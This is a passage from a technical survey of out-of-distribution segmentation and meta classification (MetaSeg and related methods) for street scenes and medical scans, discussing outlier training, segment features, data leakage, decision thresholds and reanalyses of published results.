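The six methods with the highest AUPRC in the survey's RoadObstacle21 table all train on outliers. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, however, PixOOD has the highest AUPRC, 85.1%, without training on outliers. Outlier training is therefore most attractive when the developer lacks a strong pretrained network or needs one network to produce both labels and warnings.

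### Learning the samples or learning novelty

A network trained on sample outliers might learn to recognise those samples and little else. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* raises this risk, along with the question of whether the kinds of objects used in training still count as out-of-distribution. If the training outliers include cats, flagging a cat is no longer evidence that the network can detect unknown objects.

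The main evidence against this worry is that training the network with entropy maximization on COCO images improves detection of real obstacles, including crates and pallets, in LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21. These test sets share no images with the training outliers, but some of the objects are similar. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the COCO images include cats, which look like the dogs in the test data.

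Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of such overlap by removing the 20 of their 90 object types that also occurred in the test sets. For one detector, this lowered average precision on LostAndFound from 29.2% to 25.6%, while removing 20 types that did not occur in the test sets lowered it to 25.1%. For another detector, each change lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points on any test set. The loss seems to come from having less variety rather than from losing the matching types.

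Tian and colleagues found that a single random COCO class can be enough to train PEBAL, even if it is an object unlikely to appear on a road, such as a dining table. Over six random selections, training with 1% of the classes gave an average AUPRC of 53.6% on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, compared with 57.9% for three quarters of the classes. This suggests that the network learns more than the appearance of the COCO objects used in training.

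A network retrained with pasted objects may have learned to spot pasted objects rather than unknown objects in general. On the hidden Fishyscapes images, an early version of the two-head method had an AUPRC of 96.8% on pasted objects but 31.3% on real ones, and PEBAL had 92.4% and 44.2%. Some of this gap must have other causes, because maximum softmax, which uses no outliers in training, also falls from 12.9% to 1.8%. But the survey leaves Fishyscapes Static, which contains the pasted objects, out of its comparison because they have the same kind of artificial edges as pasted training objects.

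The choice of outliers can also make the approach look worse than it is. One study found below-average results for training with outliers, but it averaged over many outlier sets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. Bevandić (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, responds by recommending a very diverse set such as ImageNet. This is a fair reply, but it implies that the method works only with suitable outliers.

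There is a theoretical reason why no method can detect novelty without some such choice. Chan and colleagues point out in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* that rarity depends on how one represents the data. An invertible change of representation can stretch sparse regions and squeeze dense ones until the density is the same everywhere and nothing looks rare. Comparing the density of ordinary data with that of a reference set of anomalies removes the problem:

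$$I^{\text{rel}}(z) = -\log \frac{p(z)}{p^{\text{anom}}(z)}$$

A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The outlier images represent $p^{\text{anom}}$, so the choice of images reflects what the developer expects unknown objects to look like. COCO objects seem to be a good reference for solid objects on a road, but they are a less obvious choice for smoke, a hole in the asphalt or an artefact in a lung scan. The street-scene results give little reason to expect good warnings in those cases.

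## Building a classifier that judges each segment

Pixel scores raise many false alarms along ordinary edges. A segment offers more evidence than a single pixel because it also has a size, a shape and an interior. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) used this evidence to train a small second model that predicts whether a segment is correct or false without needing the true labels. They call the task meta classification and their software MetaSeg.

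MetaSeg leaves the segmentation network unchanged and needs only its softmax probabilities and a few hundred labelled images. Its original form detects ordinary mistakes on familiar kinds of images, such as a piece of wall labelled "person". The same procedure can later judge OoD proposals.

### Turning a segment into a list of numbers

MetaSeg first splits the label map into segments and divides each segment into an interior and a boundary. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the same segment, and otherwise to the boundary.

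Splitting each segment into boundary and interior separates the usual uncertainty at edges from uncertainty inside the segment. A segment of 5 by 4 pixels has 14 boundary pixels out of 20, compared with 396 out of 10,000 for a segment of 100 by 100. The mean uncertainty of a small segment therefore mostly reflects its edge. High uncertainty in the interior is a better sign that the label is wrong.

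MetaSeg describes each segment by 15 numbers plus one mean probability per class. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, this makes 34 features.

| Group | Features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Mean over the segment, its interior and its boundary, and the first two means multiplied by a size ratio | 5 |
| Probability margin | The same five, using margin-based dispersion | 5 |
| Size | Pixels in the segment ($S$), interior ($S_{in}$) and boundary ($S_{bd}$), and the ratios $S/S_{bd}$ and $S_{in}/S_{bd}$ | 5 |
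| Class | Mean probability of each class over the segment | 19 |

For example, the mean margin-based dispersion over the interior is

$$\bar{D}_{in} = \frac{1}{S_{in}} \sum_{z \in \text{interior}} D_z$$

where $D_z$ is the score $u_{\text{margin}}$ from above at pixel $z$.

The ratio $S/S_{bd}$ is low for ragged segments, which have a lot of boundary for their size. Rottmann and Schubert (2019) observe in *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating for the Semantic Segmentation* that wrong predictions often have such shapes. However, the ratio also grows with size. It is 1.4 for the 5-by-4 rectangle and 25 for the 100-by-100 square, although neither is ragged. The other ratio, $S_{in}/S_{bd}$, is always one less, so it adds no information to a linear model.

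The experiments exclude segments with no interior, meaning those that do not contain a 3-by-3 block of pixels. For one of the networks, this removed 21% of the segments. The classifier would therefore not judge a distant pedestrian who is only two pixels wide.

### Fitting the classifier

The training labels come from comparing the segments with human annotations. If a segment's IoU with the true regions of its predicted class is 0, the segment is false ($y = 0$). Otherwise it is correct ($y = 1$). MetaSeg then standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and fits a logistic regression:

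$$P(\text{correct}) = \tau(b + w \cdot x), \qquad \tau(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of standardised features, $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. Writing $\tau_i$ for the predicted probability of segment $i$, the fit minimises the standard logistic loss plus a penalty on the weights:

$$\sum_i \big[-y_i \log \tau_i - (1 - y_i) \log(1 - \tau_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

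(The paper prints $1 - \log \tau_i$ in place of $\log(1 - \tau_i)$, which seems to be a slip.)

The LASSO penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more features. As Rottmann and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from a high value, the interior margin was the first feature to get a non-zero weight. It did better by itself than the mean entropy. Adding the boundary margin and the class probabilities gave the next large gain. On street scenes, the fit without the penalty had practically the same AUROC, so the penalty is mainly useful for finding which features matter.

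### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a network labels a rectangle of 5 by 4 pixels "person". The segment has 6 interior and 14 boundary pixels. The margin-based dispersion averages 0.60 over the interior and 0.80 over the boundary, and the mean probability of "person" is 0.50.

In this invented example, the interior dispersion of the training segments has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the standardised value is (0.60 − 0.40)/0.20 = 1.00. The other features are standardised the same way, and the penalty has left only four non-zero weights.

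| Feature | Value | Standardised | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based dispersion, interior | 0.60 | 1.00 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| Margin-based dispersion, boundary | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| $S/S_{bd}$ | 1.43 | −0.79 | 0.5 | −0.39 |
| Mean probability of "person" | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The products add up to −1.69. Adding the constant 1.1 gives −0.59, and $\tau(-0.59) = 0.36$. The segment has a 36% chance of being correct and a 64% chance of being false, so a threshold of 50% flags it.

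If the interior dispersion were 0.20 and the other three features stayed the same, the total would be 1.81 and the chance that the segment is correct would be 86%. The mean dispersion over the whole segment would fall only from 0.74 to 0.62, because most of its pixels are boundary. A classifier without the interior feature would therefore have much less information for distinguishing the two cases.

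### Predicting the overlap as a number

Meta regression uses the same features to predict a segment's IoU instead of a yes-or-no answer. Rottmann and colleagues use ordinary linear regression, with a modified IoU as the target.

The modification is needed because the ordinary IoU can give a low score to a correctly labeled fragment. Suppose a true region of vegetation has 1,000 pixels. The network labels 300 of them on the left and 600 on the right as vegetation, but labels the 100 pixels between them as traffic light. The left fragment is entirely correct, yet its IoU is only 300/1,000 = 0.30.

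Adjusted IoU leaves out the true pixels that other predicted segments of the same class already cover. For a predicted segment $k$, let $K'$ be the union of all true segments of the same class that overlap $k$, and let $Q$ be the pixels of the other predicted segments of that class. Then

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{adj}}(k) = \frac{|k \cap K'|}{|k \cup (K' \setminus Q)|}$$

The adjusted IoU is 300/(1,000 − 600) = 0.75 for the left fragment and 600/(1,000 − 300) = 0.86 for the right one. The 100 mislabelled pixels still lower both values. Adjusted IoU is never lower than ordinary IoU, and the two are 0 in exactly the same cases, so the choice between them affects meta regression but not meta classification.

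Rottmann and colleagues also considered the share of a segment that lies inside the true region. They rejected it as the sole measure because a tiny segment inside a large object would get a perfect score.

Other methods apply the same idea to whole images or single pixels. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality* (2018) trains a second neural network on the image, the predicted mask and the uncertainty map. *MetaErr* (2026) also predicts one IoU per image. A single score per image suits a scan with a single organ. However, in *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2019) point out that a street image has about 150 segments, and that running a second network on each would be infeasible.

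At the other extreme, Lucke, Krajewska-Travar and colleagues (2026) judge every pixel in microscope images of nuclear fuel particles in *UA-Net*. Their small second model detected misclassified pixels with 93.5% sensitivity and 91.8% specificity. Determining whether a whole object is wrong would still require combining these pixel-level predictions.

### Results on street scenes and brain tumours

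Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg on the 500 Cityscapes validation images with two versions of DeepLabv3+. The version with the Xception65 backbone reaches an mIoU of 79.7%, while the one with MobilenetV2, which is designed for mobile devices, reaches 61.9%. They also trained two networks on BraTS2017, a set of brain tumour MRI scans, and judged the segments slice by slice. The table gives averages over ten random 50/50 splits into training and validation sets.

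| | Xception65, streets | MobilenetV2, streets | 2D network, tumours | 3D network, tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 45,194 | 42,261 | 22,242 | 24,397 |
| False segments | 11,331 | 17,671 | 2,603 | 3,331 |
| Accuracy, calling every segment correct | 74.9% | 58.2% | 88.3% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy, MetaSeg | 81.9% | 78.9% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| AUROC, mean entropy only | 77.9% | 76.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
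| AUROC, MetaSeg | 87.7% | 86.8% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Regression $R^2$, mean entropy only | 49.0% | 49.1% | 77.3% | 72.9% |
| Regression $R^2$, all features | 75.0% | 81.5% | 84.2% | 79.6% |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in adjusted IoU that the regression explains. The typical error of the predicted IoU was 0.18 for Xception65 and 0.13 for MobilenetV2.

For Xception65, the classifier caught an average of 6,851 false segments, or 60%, and missed 4,480. Its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 3,700 correct segments. That is roughly 21 flagged segments per image, too many for a car to brake for each one. About 14 of the 21 are false, and the classifier misses another 9 false segments per image.

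For MobilenetV2, the classifier detected 14,976 false segments (85%) and missed 2,695. But it also flagged about a quarter of the correct segments, compared with 11% for Xception65. The AUROC was nearly the same for both networks, so the higher detection rate probably reflects how common false segments are in the weaker network's output. When 42% of segments are false, the classifier labels more segments as false at a 50% threshold.

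On the tumour scans, mean entropy was already a strong predictor, and the other features added less. Accuracy is misleading on these scans because labelling every segment as correct gives 88.3% for the 2D network without finding any errors. MetaSeg's 89.4% therefore looks like almost no gain, even though its AUROC is 92%.

Mean entropy is also a weak baseline for street scenes. In the later experiment by Rottmann and Schubert, it explained 54% of the variation in adjusted IoU, while the mean margin alone explained 72% and all 61 features together explained 82%. Replacing entropy with the mean margin therefore provides much of the gain, even without combining features.

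### Which features carry the information

Rottmann and Schubert ran MobilenetV2 on 16 nested crops of each Cityscapes image and compared groups of features. The five size features alone gave an AUROC of 84.4%, almost as high as the 85.1% from the margin features and the 84.7% from the entropy features. The mean class probabilities alone gave only 64.7%, and all features together gave 87.4%. The groups overlap, because some margin and entropy features include a size ratio. Even so, a classifier that uses only a segment's size and outline can apparently achieve most of MetaSeg's performance.

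Studies of liver lesions reached similar conclusions. *Using uncertainty estimation to reduce false positives in liver lesion detection* (2021) notes that false lesions tend to be smaller than real ones, and uses maximum diameter as a feature alongside mean uncertainty. A follow-up by Bhat, Pluim and colleagues, *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection* (2022), used MR scans of 71 patients and CT scans of 118. It found that uncertainty features tended to contribute little to removing false lesions.

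Uncertainty may still be useful in medical images. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (Biswas, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of several networks on whole-body cancer scans. Disagreement between the networks was consistently high where they marked healthy tissue as a lesion, but it varied much more where they missed a lesion. But uncertainty may add little to a classifier that already has a lesion's size and shape.

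A few features are usually enough. Rottmann and Schubert added features one at a time, choosing the most helpful one at each step. Six features explained 80.2% of the variation in adjusted IoU, against 81.7% for all 61. Colling, Rottmann and colleagues adapted MetaSeg to lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, in *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (2021). They needed about 15 of 124 features for nearly full performance. Adding uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout raised the AUROC only from 91.16% to 91.17%, so the extra runs were not worthwhile there.

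### Logistic regression, boosting or a neural network

More flexible models can use combinations of features, for example treating high uncertainty differently in small and large segments. Gradient boosting does this with a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The table compares AUROC values in per cent.

| Data | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
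|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, strong network (Heinert and colleagues) | 95.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Cityscapes, weak network (Heinert and colleagues) | 83.2 | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Cityscapes, MobilenetV2 with crops (Rottmann and Schubert) | 87.4 | – | 89.9 |
| VIPER, simulated video (Maag and colleagues) | 83.4 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| KITTI, real video (Maag and colleagues) | 85.1 | 88.7 | 87.4 |

The first two rows come from *Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks* (Heinert, Tilgner and colleagues, 2024). The paper's strong network has an mIoU of 83.5%, and its weak one, trained on only 50 images, has 46.3%. The flexible models gain 1 to 4 points over logistic regression, while the choice of segmentation network changes the AUROC by about 12 points.

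Heinert and colleagues also let the classifier use the features of neighbouring segments, since a person surrounded by sky is unlikely. This raised the AUROC on the strong network to 96.1%, only 0.2 points above boosting, and did not improve the predicted IoU. They chose the model designs on the same data split they used for the results, which could explain such a small difference.

Logistic regression is a sensible first choice because it is hard to overfit and each weight shows how a feature affects the prediction. Boosting is worth trying next, provided the test data are properly separate from the training data.

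### Where the labelled segments come from

The classifier needs training images that were not used to train the segmentation network. Networks are usually more confident and more accurate on their own training images, so a classifier trained on them would learn the wrong relation between uncertainty and error. Colling and colleagues exclude the network's training data for this reason. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, by contrast, takes its quality labels from the training set, which is risky if the network has overfitted.

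A few hundred images can supply enough examples because each image contains many segments. The 500 Cityscapes images contain more than 40,000 segments. Maag and colleagues had only 142 labelled images from KITTI, a set of German street videos. These gave them 4,877 segments, and they used about 3,400 for training. They also added each segment's features from up to ten earlier frames. With 41 features per frame, the current frame and ten earlier ones give 451 inputs, and they observed overfitting as the number of frames grew.

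One experiment replaced the human labels with the output of a stronger segmentation network. A boosting model trained on about 27,000 segments labelled this way predicted IoU almost as well as one trained on the human labels ($R^2$ of 86.9% against 87.0%). It was somewhat worse at detecting false segments (AUROC of 86.4% against 88.7%). The method saves human labelling, but it labels any mistake that both networks make as correct. This is a serious drawback if the mistakes that matter most are ones many networks share.

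### Splitting by image, not by segment

Segments from one image share the same lighting, camera and surroundings. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the classifier can learn peculiarities of that image that help on the test set but not on new images. This is called data leakage, and it is worse in video, where consecutive frames show the same objects.

Colling and colleagues used lidar data with ten scans per second, so consecutive scans were very similar. To keep similar scans from appearing in both the training and test data, they divided the recording into ten separate stretches and always tested the classifier on a stretch it had not been trained on. For one network, boosting had an AUROC of 97.2% on the training stretches and 90.6% on the held-out one, while AUPRC fell from 91.3% to 73.5%. A random split by segment would probably have hidden part of this drop.

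Maag and colleagues, by contrast, randomly sampled 38,000 segments from 13 simulated videos, apparently without keeping training and test videos separate. Because segments with at least 1,000 interior pixels stayed in view for 19.9 frames on average, many test segments must have had near-copies in the training set. Their results are therefore probably optimistic, especially for boosting, which can memorise more than a linear model. This may be one reason why boosting gains more in their study than in Heinert and colleagues' study.

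The original MetaSeg results may have a milder form of the same problem. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019), a later review, describes splitting the set of all segments into training and validation parts, so both parts could contain segments from the same images. The close match between training and validation scores therefore does not rule out leakage. But a linear model with 34 features can hardly memorise 500 separate street images, so the effect on the Cityscapes results is probably small. It could be larger for the tumour scans, where neighbouring slices show nearly the same tumour.

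It is safest to keep everything from one image in the same split, along with whole drives for video and whole patients for scans. Bhat and colleagues split their MR dataset by patient, with 50 for training, 5 for validation and 16 for testing. Choices such as the penalty, the features and the threshold should also be made on data separate from the final test set. Rottmann and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $\lambda$ on the validation half slightly biased their classification results.

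### Class balance and the decision threshold

False segments are usually the minority. Rottmann and colleagues did not correct for this, so with their 50% threshold the classifier tends to label segments correct. A common remedy is to give false segments more weight in the loss. If there are three correct segments for every false one, a weight of 3 balances the two groups. An estimated 30% chance that a segment is false then rises to about 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 56%, so a 50% threshold flags the segment.

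For logistic regression, lowering the threshold to 25% without reweighting has nearly the same effect. It also keeps the output interpretable as a probability, which makes it the better option in most cases. With an unweighted model, a developer can derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors:

$$\text{flag if} \quad P(\text{false}) > \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

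If missing a false segment is four times as bad as flagging a correct one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

This rule only works if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. Colling and colleagues checked this by grouping their classifiers' outputs into ten bins. The average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, and the largest gap in any bin was 10.7 points. They tested on the same kind of data they trained on, so the probabilities could be less reliable in bad weather or with another scanner.

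When it is unknown how harmful misses are relative to false alarms, the threshold can be chosen using a separate set of labelled examples. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* chose the threshold with the highest F1 on 30% of the cases and applied it unchanged to the other 70%. Maximising F1 still implies a particular trade-off between the two kinds of error, and a hospital may want a different one.

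Another option is to limit the errors directly. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a small labelled set to decide how far to shrink a predicted mask. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of false-positive pixels in the remaining mask and how often the limit must hold. The guarantee applies to the pixels of an image, so users cannot tell from it how many of the flagged segments are really false.

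### When one overlapping pixel is enough

MetaSeg counts a segment as correct if it overlaps a ground-truth segment of the same class at all. A "person" segment of 1,000 pixels that shares one pixel with a real person has an IoU of at most 0.001, but it gets the same training label as a perfect outline. Bhat and colleagues use the same rule for liver lesions, counting a detection as a true positive if it overlaps a real lesion at all.

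The rule favours large segments because they are more likely to touch a region of the right class by chance. This may partly explain why size predicts correctness so well. It also means a high probability of being correct is weak evidence that the outline is good enough to steer around or plan a treatment with.

A developer can require more overlap, for example by counting every segment with an adjusted IoU below 0.5 as false, and then refit the classifier. Smith and Ferrie use a similar condition in their panoptic tests, where a pixel counts as correct only if its segment also overlaps a true one by a minimum amount. Meta regression needs no fixed cut-off during training, so the user can choose one afterwards.

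Neither change helps when a large, otherwise accurate segment contains a small, dangerous error. If the network labels a 400-pixel crate as part of a 400,000-pixel road segment and gets the rest of the road right, the segment has an IoU of 0.999 and passes any reasonable cut-off.

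## Using the segment classifier on unknown objects

MetaSeg was designed to find ordinary mistakes on familiar kinds of images, but researchers have used it in two ways to find unknown objects. They can apply it directly to the segments of the label map and treat low predicted quality as a sign of an unknown object, or they can group uncertain pixels into OoD proposals and train a new classifier to discard the false ones. OoD proposals can reveal an object that the label map hides, but the new classifier needs labelled examples of unknown objects, which makes its results harder to trust.

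### Flagging badly labelled segments

Oberdiek and colleagues applied MetaSeg to the label map in the A2D2 experiment described above, where they detected 77.3% of the large tractors. Using only familiar data, they trained a small neural network to predict each segment's IoU from 75 features. In the new images, they flagged segments with a predicted IoU below 0.5 and kept only the flagged segments whose predicted class was one of 12, such as person, car, traffic sign or fence.

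This only works if the network labels unknown objects badly and the second model detects the bad labels. To check this, Oberdiek and colleagues merged the classes of both datasets into seven broad categories. The network's mIoU was 92.2% on Cityscapes and 77.4% on A2D2. When they scored only the A2D2 segments with the lowest predicted IoU, the mIoU fell to about 20%. The predictions still identified bad regions, although less well than on Cityscapes.

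The method flagged an average of 0.06 segments per image on Cityscapes and 0.82 on A2D2, or roughly 1,700 segments in the 2,100 A2D2 images. Only 1.3% of those 1,700 were tractors. Most of the others showed vegetation, road barriers, buildings or trucks. The barriers were almost all motorway fences, and many of the buildings were tunnels or bridges over the road. The method flagged none of the 29 large pedestrians and almost none of the nearly 600 poles.

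A flag therefore mostly means that a segment looks unlike Cityscapes, either because the object is unknown or because a known object looks different. This is useful for deciding which images to label next, but less so for a moving car, because the car shouldn't brake for every tunnel. The 12 classes also leave out road, so the method cannot flag a crate that the network has labelled as road.

### Grouping the flagged objects

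Oberdiek and colleagues also looked for similarities among the flagged segments. They cropped the image around each segment and used a network pretrained on ImageNet to extract 2,048 features from each crop. They reduced these features to 50 numbers and then to a position on a two-dimensional map, where similar crops lie close together. The tractors formed a cluster near the trucks, even though no step used A2D2 labels. A developer could label such a cluster and add it to the training data as a new class.

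Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) extended this to video in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects*. They used three sets of driving scenes:

- Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) has 20 real videos with 13 types of object, such as umbrellas and scooters.
- CARLA-WildLife (CWL) has 26 simulated videos with 18 types, such as dogs and canoes.
- Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS) has 44 real videos, mostly of moving objects such as dogs and balls.

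In the WOS videos, three dogs formed three separate clusters, so the method grouped objects by appearance rather than by kind. Some clusters contained only false alarms, such as legs, pavements and shadows.

*Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses the first problem by using CLIP to compare the cut-outs with a text query such as "dog". It also links the cut-outs of one object across frames, so a good match in one frame retrieves the whole sequence. When the RbA score was used to find the objects, the retrieval AUPRC was 52% on SOS, 59% on WOS and 37% on CWL. With entropy after retraining, it was 38%, 26% and 26%, so retrieval depends heavily on detection quality.

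### From uncertain pixels to proposals

Chan and colleagues form their segments from uncertainty instead of predicted classes. They flag every pixel whose normalised entropy is at least a threshold $t$ and treat each connected group of flagged pixels as an OoD proposal. A crate that the network labels as road can therefore still produce a proposal if its pixels have high enough entropy.

A low threshold catches more objects but also creates many false proposals. A logistic regression then uses 83 features to classify each proposal as true or false, and Chan and colleagues discard those classified as false. Most of the features resemble MetaSeg's, but others include the variance of the uncertainty within the proposal, the proposal's position in the image, and the predicted classes of the pixels around it.

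The segment classifier was tested on the 1,203 LostAndFound test images, with and without entropy maximization, the retraining described above. Each entry in the table gives the number of false alarms, then the number of missed objects. The table covers only the road, so a false alarm on a building does not count.

| Threshold $t$ | Original network | Original network with classifier | Retrained network | Retrained network with classifier |
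|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33,584 / 77 | 386 / 314 | 21,967 / 99 | 245 / 302 |
| 0.2 | 19,456 / 136 | 454 / 307 | 17,000 / 127 | 271 / 303 |
| 0.3 | 7,349 / 218 | 412 / 302 | 8,068 / 191 | 290 / 308 |
| 0.4 | 3,214 / 377 | 280 / 435 | 4,035 / 289 | 251 / 359 |
| 0.5 | 809 / 662 | 94 / 686 | 1,215 / 415 | 145 / 447 |
| 0.6 | 158 / 1,084 | 26 / 1,093 | 327 / 613 | 49 / 619 |
| 0.7 | 10 / 1,511 | 3 / 1,512 | 135 / 879 | 21 / 881 |

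With the retrained network and a threshold of 0.3, the classifier removes 96% of the false alarms, reducing them from 8,068 to 290, or from nearly seven per image to about one in every four images. But missed objects rise from 191 to 308, because the classifier discards every proposal on 117 objects that the entropy threshold had found.

The published F1 scores imply that the images contain about 1,660 labelled objects, counting an object once for each image it appears in, so the share of objects found falls from 88% to 81% with the classifier. The classifier removes about 66 false alarms for each object it loses. If a missed object is more than about 66 times as bad as a false alarm, the unfiltered proposals are better than this version of the classifier. A developer could make the classifier more lenient, but the published counts cover only one setting per entropy threshold.

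### Where the improvement comes from

Chan and colleagues report that their method cuts total errors by 52%, from 1,242 to 598. The original network made 1,242 errors at a threshold of 0.6 without a classifier, while the retrained network made 598 at a threshold of 0.3 with a classifier. The comparison therefore changes the network, the threshold and the use of a classifier at once.

The original network with a threshold of 0.3 and a classifier makes 714 errors. This combination accounts for 528 of the 644 errors removed, and retraining accounts for the other 116. Retraining lowers false alarms from 412 to 290 but raises missed objects from 302 to 308.

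Retraining looks more important if it comes first. At a threshold of 0.6 and without a classifier, it reduces the errors from 1,242 to 940. Lowering the threshold and adding the classifier then removes another 342. Together, these two changes remove more errors than retraining does in either order.

Lowering the threshold cuts missed objects from 1,084 to 308 without retraining the network. The classifier makes the lower threshold practical by removing most of the extra false alarms it causes. A developer who cannot retrain the network can therefore still get most of the published improvement.

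The benefit of retraining may also vary between runs. Chan and colleagues repeated the retraining with eight random selections of COCO images. The AUPRC on LostAndFound averaged 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.76 in their main results. They report object counts for only one retrained network, so another run could gain more or fewer than 116 objects.

One of the published F1 scores appears to be wrong. It is 0.69 for the original network at a threshold of 0.6. With about 1,660 objects, 1,084 misses leave 576 objects found, and the score should be

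$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 576}{2 \times 576 + 158 + 1{,}084} = 0.48$$

The starting F1 of 0.69 may be a copying error, because the retrained network has the same F1 at the same threshold, and there it matches the counts. With the correction, the method raises F1 by more, from 0.48 to 0.82 instead of from 0.69 to 0.82. The 52% reduction in errors is calculated directly from the counts, so it does not change.

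### Choosing the entropy threshold

Chan and colleagues chose 0.3 because lower thresholds flag too many ordinary pixels and noticeably reduce the mIoU on Cityscapes. Higher thresholds miss too many objects. At 0.6, 613 objects have no proposal even after retraining, and the classifier cannot recover an object without a proposal.

The classifier also judges proposals better at low thresholds, probably because it has more examples to learn from. With the retrained network, its AUROC is 0.985 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.944 at 0.7. Maximum softmax with the original network has an AUROC of only 0.53 at a threshold of 0.3, close to guessing. All the proposals have already passed an uncertainty threshold, so another plain uncertainty score adds little.

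At a threshold of 0.5, the retrained network with the classifier makes 592 errors, six fewer than at 0.3. It raises half as many false alarms but misses 139 more objects, so 0.3 is probably the better choice for a car.

In the table, a threshold of 0.1 gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed objects than 0.3. But the remaining proposals cover 2.70% of the road's pixels, compared with 0.06% at 0.3. A car that treated these pixels as obstacles would lose much more of its drivable surface.

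### Why one touching pixel counts

As in MetaSeg, one shared pixel is enough for a proposal to count as correct. Chan and colleagues justify this by treating every pixel as a potential road hazard, since their main aim is to overlook as few objects as possible. The rule makes sense for a first alarm, because a car can slow down before an obstacle's exact outline is available. But large proposals are more likely to meet it, as are large segments in MetaSeg, and this may partly explain the good counts at a threshold of 0.1.

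The rule affects false alarms differently. It counts a single wrongly flagged pixel as a complete false alarm, which makes the unfiltered network look very bad. Chan and colleagues note that the false proposals their classifier removes are rather small. They mention setting a minimum size instead, but do not report how many false alarms that would remove.

Size features alone gave MetaSeg most of its performance on Cityscapes, so a simple size limit might remove many of the same false alarms, although it would also discard small or distant obstacles. Some evidence suggests that the classifier uses more than size. Mean entropy was the feature most strongly correlated with a correct proposal after retraining. With the original network, the mean probability of road had the strongest correlation and mean entropy ranked seventh.

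### Replacing the logistic regression

Runtas and Petković replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network. It takes 75 features and has 17,176 adjustable parameters, compared with 76 for their logistic regression. They retrained the segmentation network and tested both classifiers on LostAndFound proposals at an entropy threshold of 0.7.

| Classifier | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
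| Logistic regression, original result | 0.944 | 0.719 |
| Logistic regression, rerun | 0.934 | 0.682 |
| Neural network | 0.968 | 0.842 |

The rerun is the fairer comparison because it uses the same retrained segmentation network. False proposals are the positive class, so the higher AUPRC means the neural network ranks them above the correct ones more reliably. The improvement was especially noticeable for proposals of only a few pixels.

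A better classifier may make little practical difference at a threshold of 0.7. In the original results at that threshold, the logistic regression left 21 false alarms and 881 missed objects. Of those objects, 879 had no proposal, so even a perfect classifier could have removed only 23 of the 902 errors. A better classifier could help more at 0.3, where the logistic regression left 290 false alarms and lost 117 objects. Runtas and Petković do not report results for that threshold.

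The neural network's main drawback is that it is harder to interpret than the logistic regression. To address this, Runtas and Petković ranked the features by their correlation with the logistic regression's output, then trained both classifiers on the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on. The logistic regression hardly improved after the first 21 features, and the neural network followed a similar but less stable pattern. They concluded that the same features matter most to both, so the loss of interpretability may not be serious.

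This is reasonable evidence about which features are useful overall. It does not explain why the neural network discarded a particular proposal, which an engineer would want to know after a collision. The neural network could also combine the same features very differently. For a safety system, the logistic regression seems the better default unless the neural network saves a meaningful number of objects.

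### Testing on the objects used for training

The most serious objection to these results is that both studies trained and tested their classifiers on LostAndFound. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a classifier is tested on each proposal after training on all the others, but those other proposals come from the same camera, the same few streets and the same collection of obstacles.

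Chan and colleagues describe leaving out segments rather than whole images or videos, so the training set could contain the same crate on the same road, photographed a moment later. This is the data leakage described above for lidar and video. The risk is greater for the neural network meta classifier. In the original results, the retrained segmentation network produced only 135 false proposals at a threshold of 0.7, so the meta classifier would have about 127 parameters per false proposal.

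Even a careful split by video would not fully answer the objection, because the classifier would still have learned from labelled unknown objects in similar streets, and a car will meet objects that nobody has labelled. Chan and colleagues also compared entropy thresholds on the same images they used for the final result, which makes the best total slightly optimistic.

The objection applies to the drop in false alarms from 8,068 to 290, because that drop depends on the segment classifier. The retrained segmentation network never saw LostAndFound during training, so the objection doesn't affect its pixel scores.

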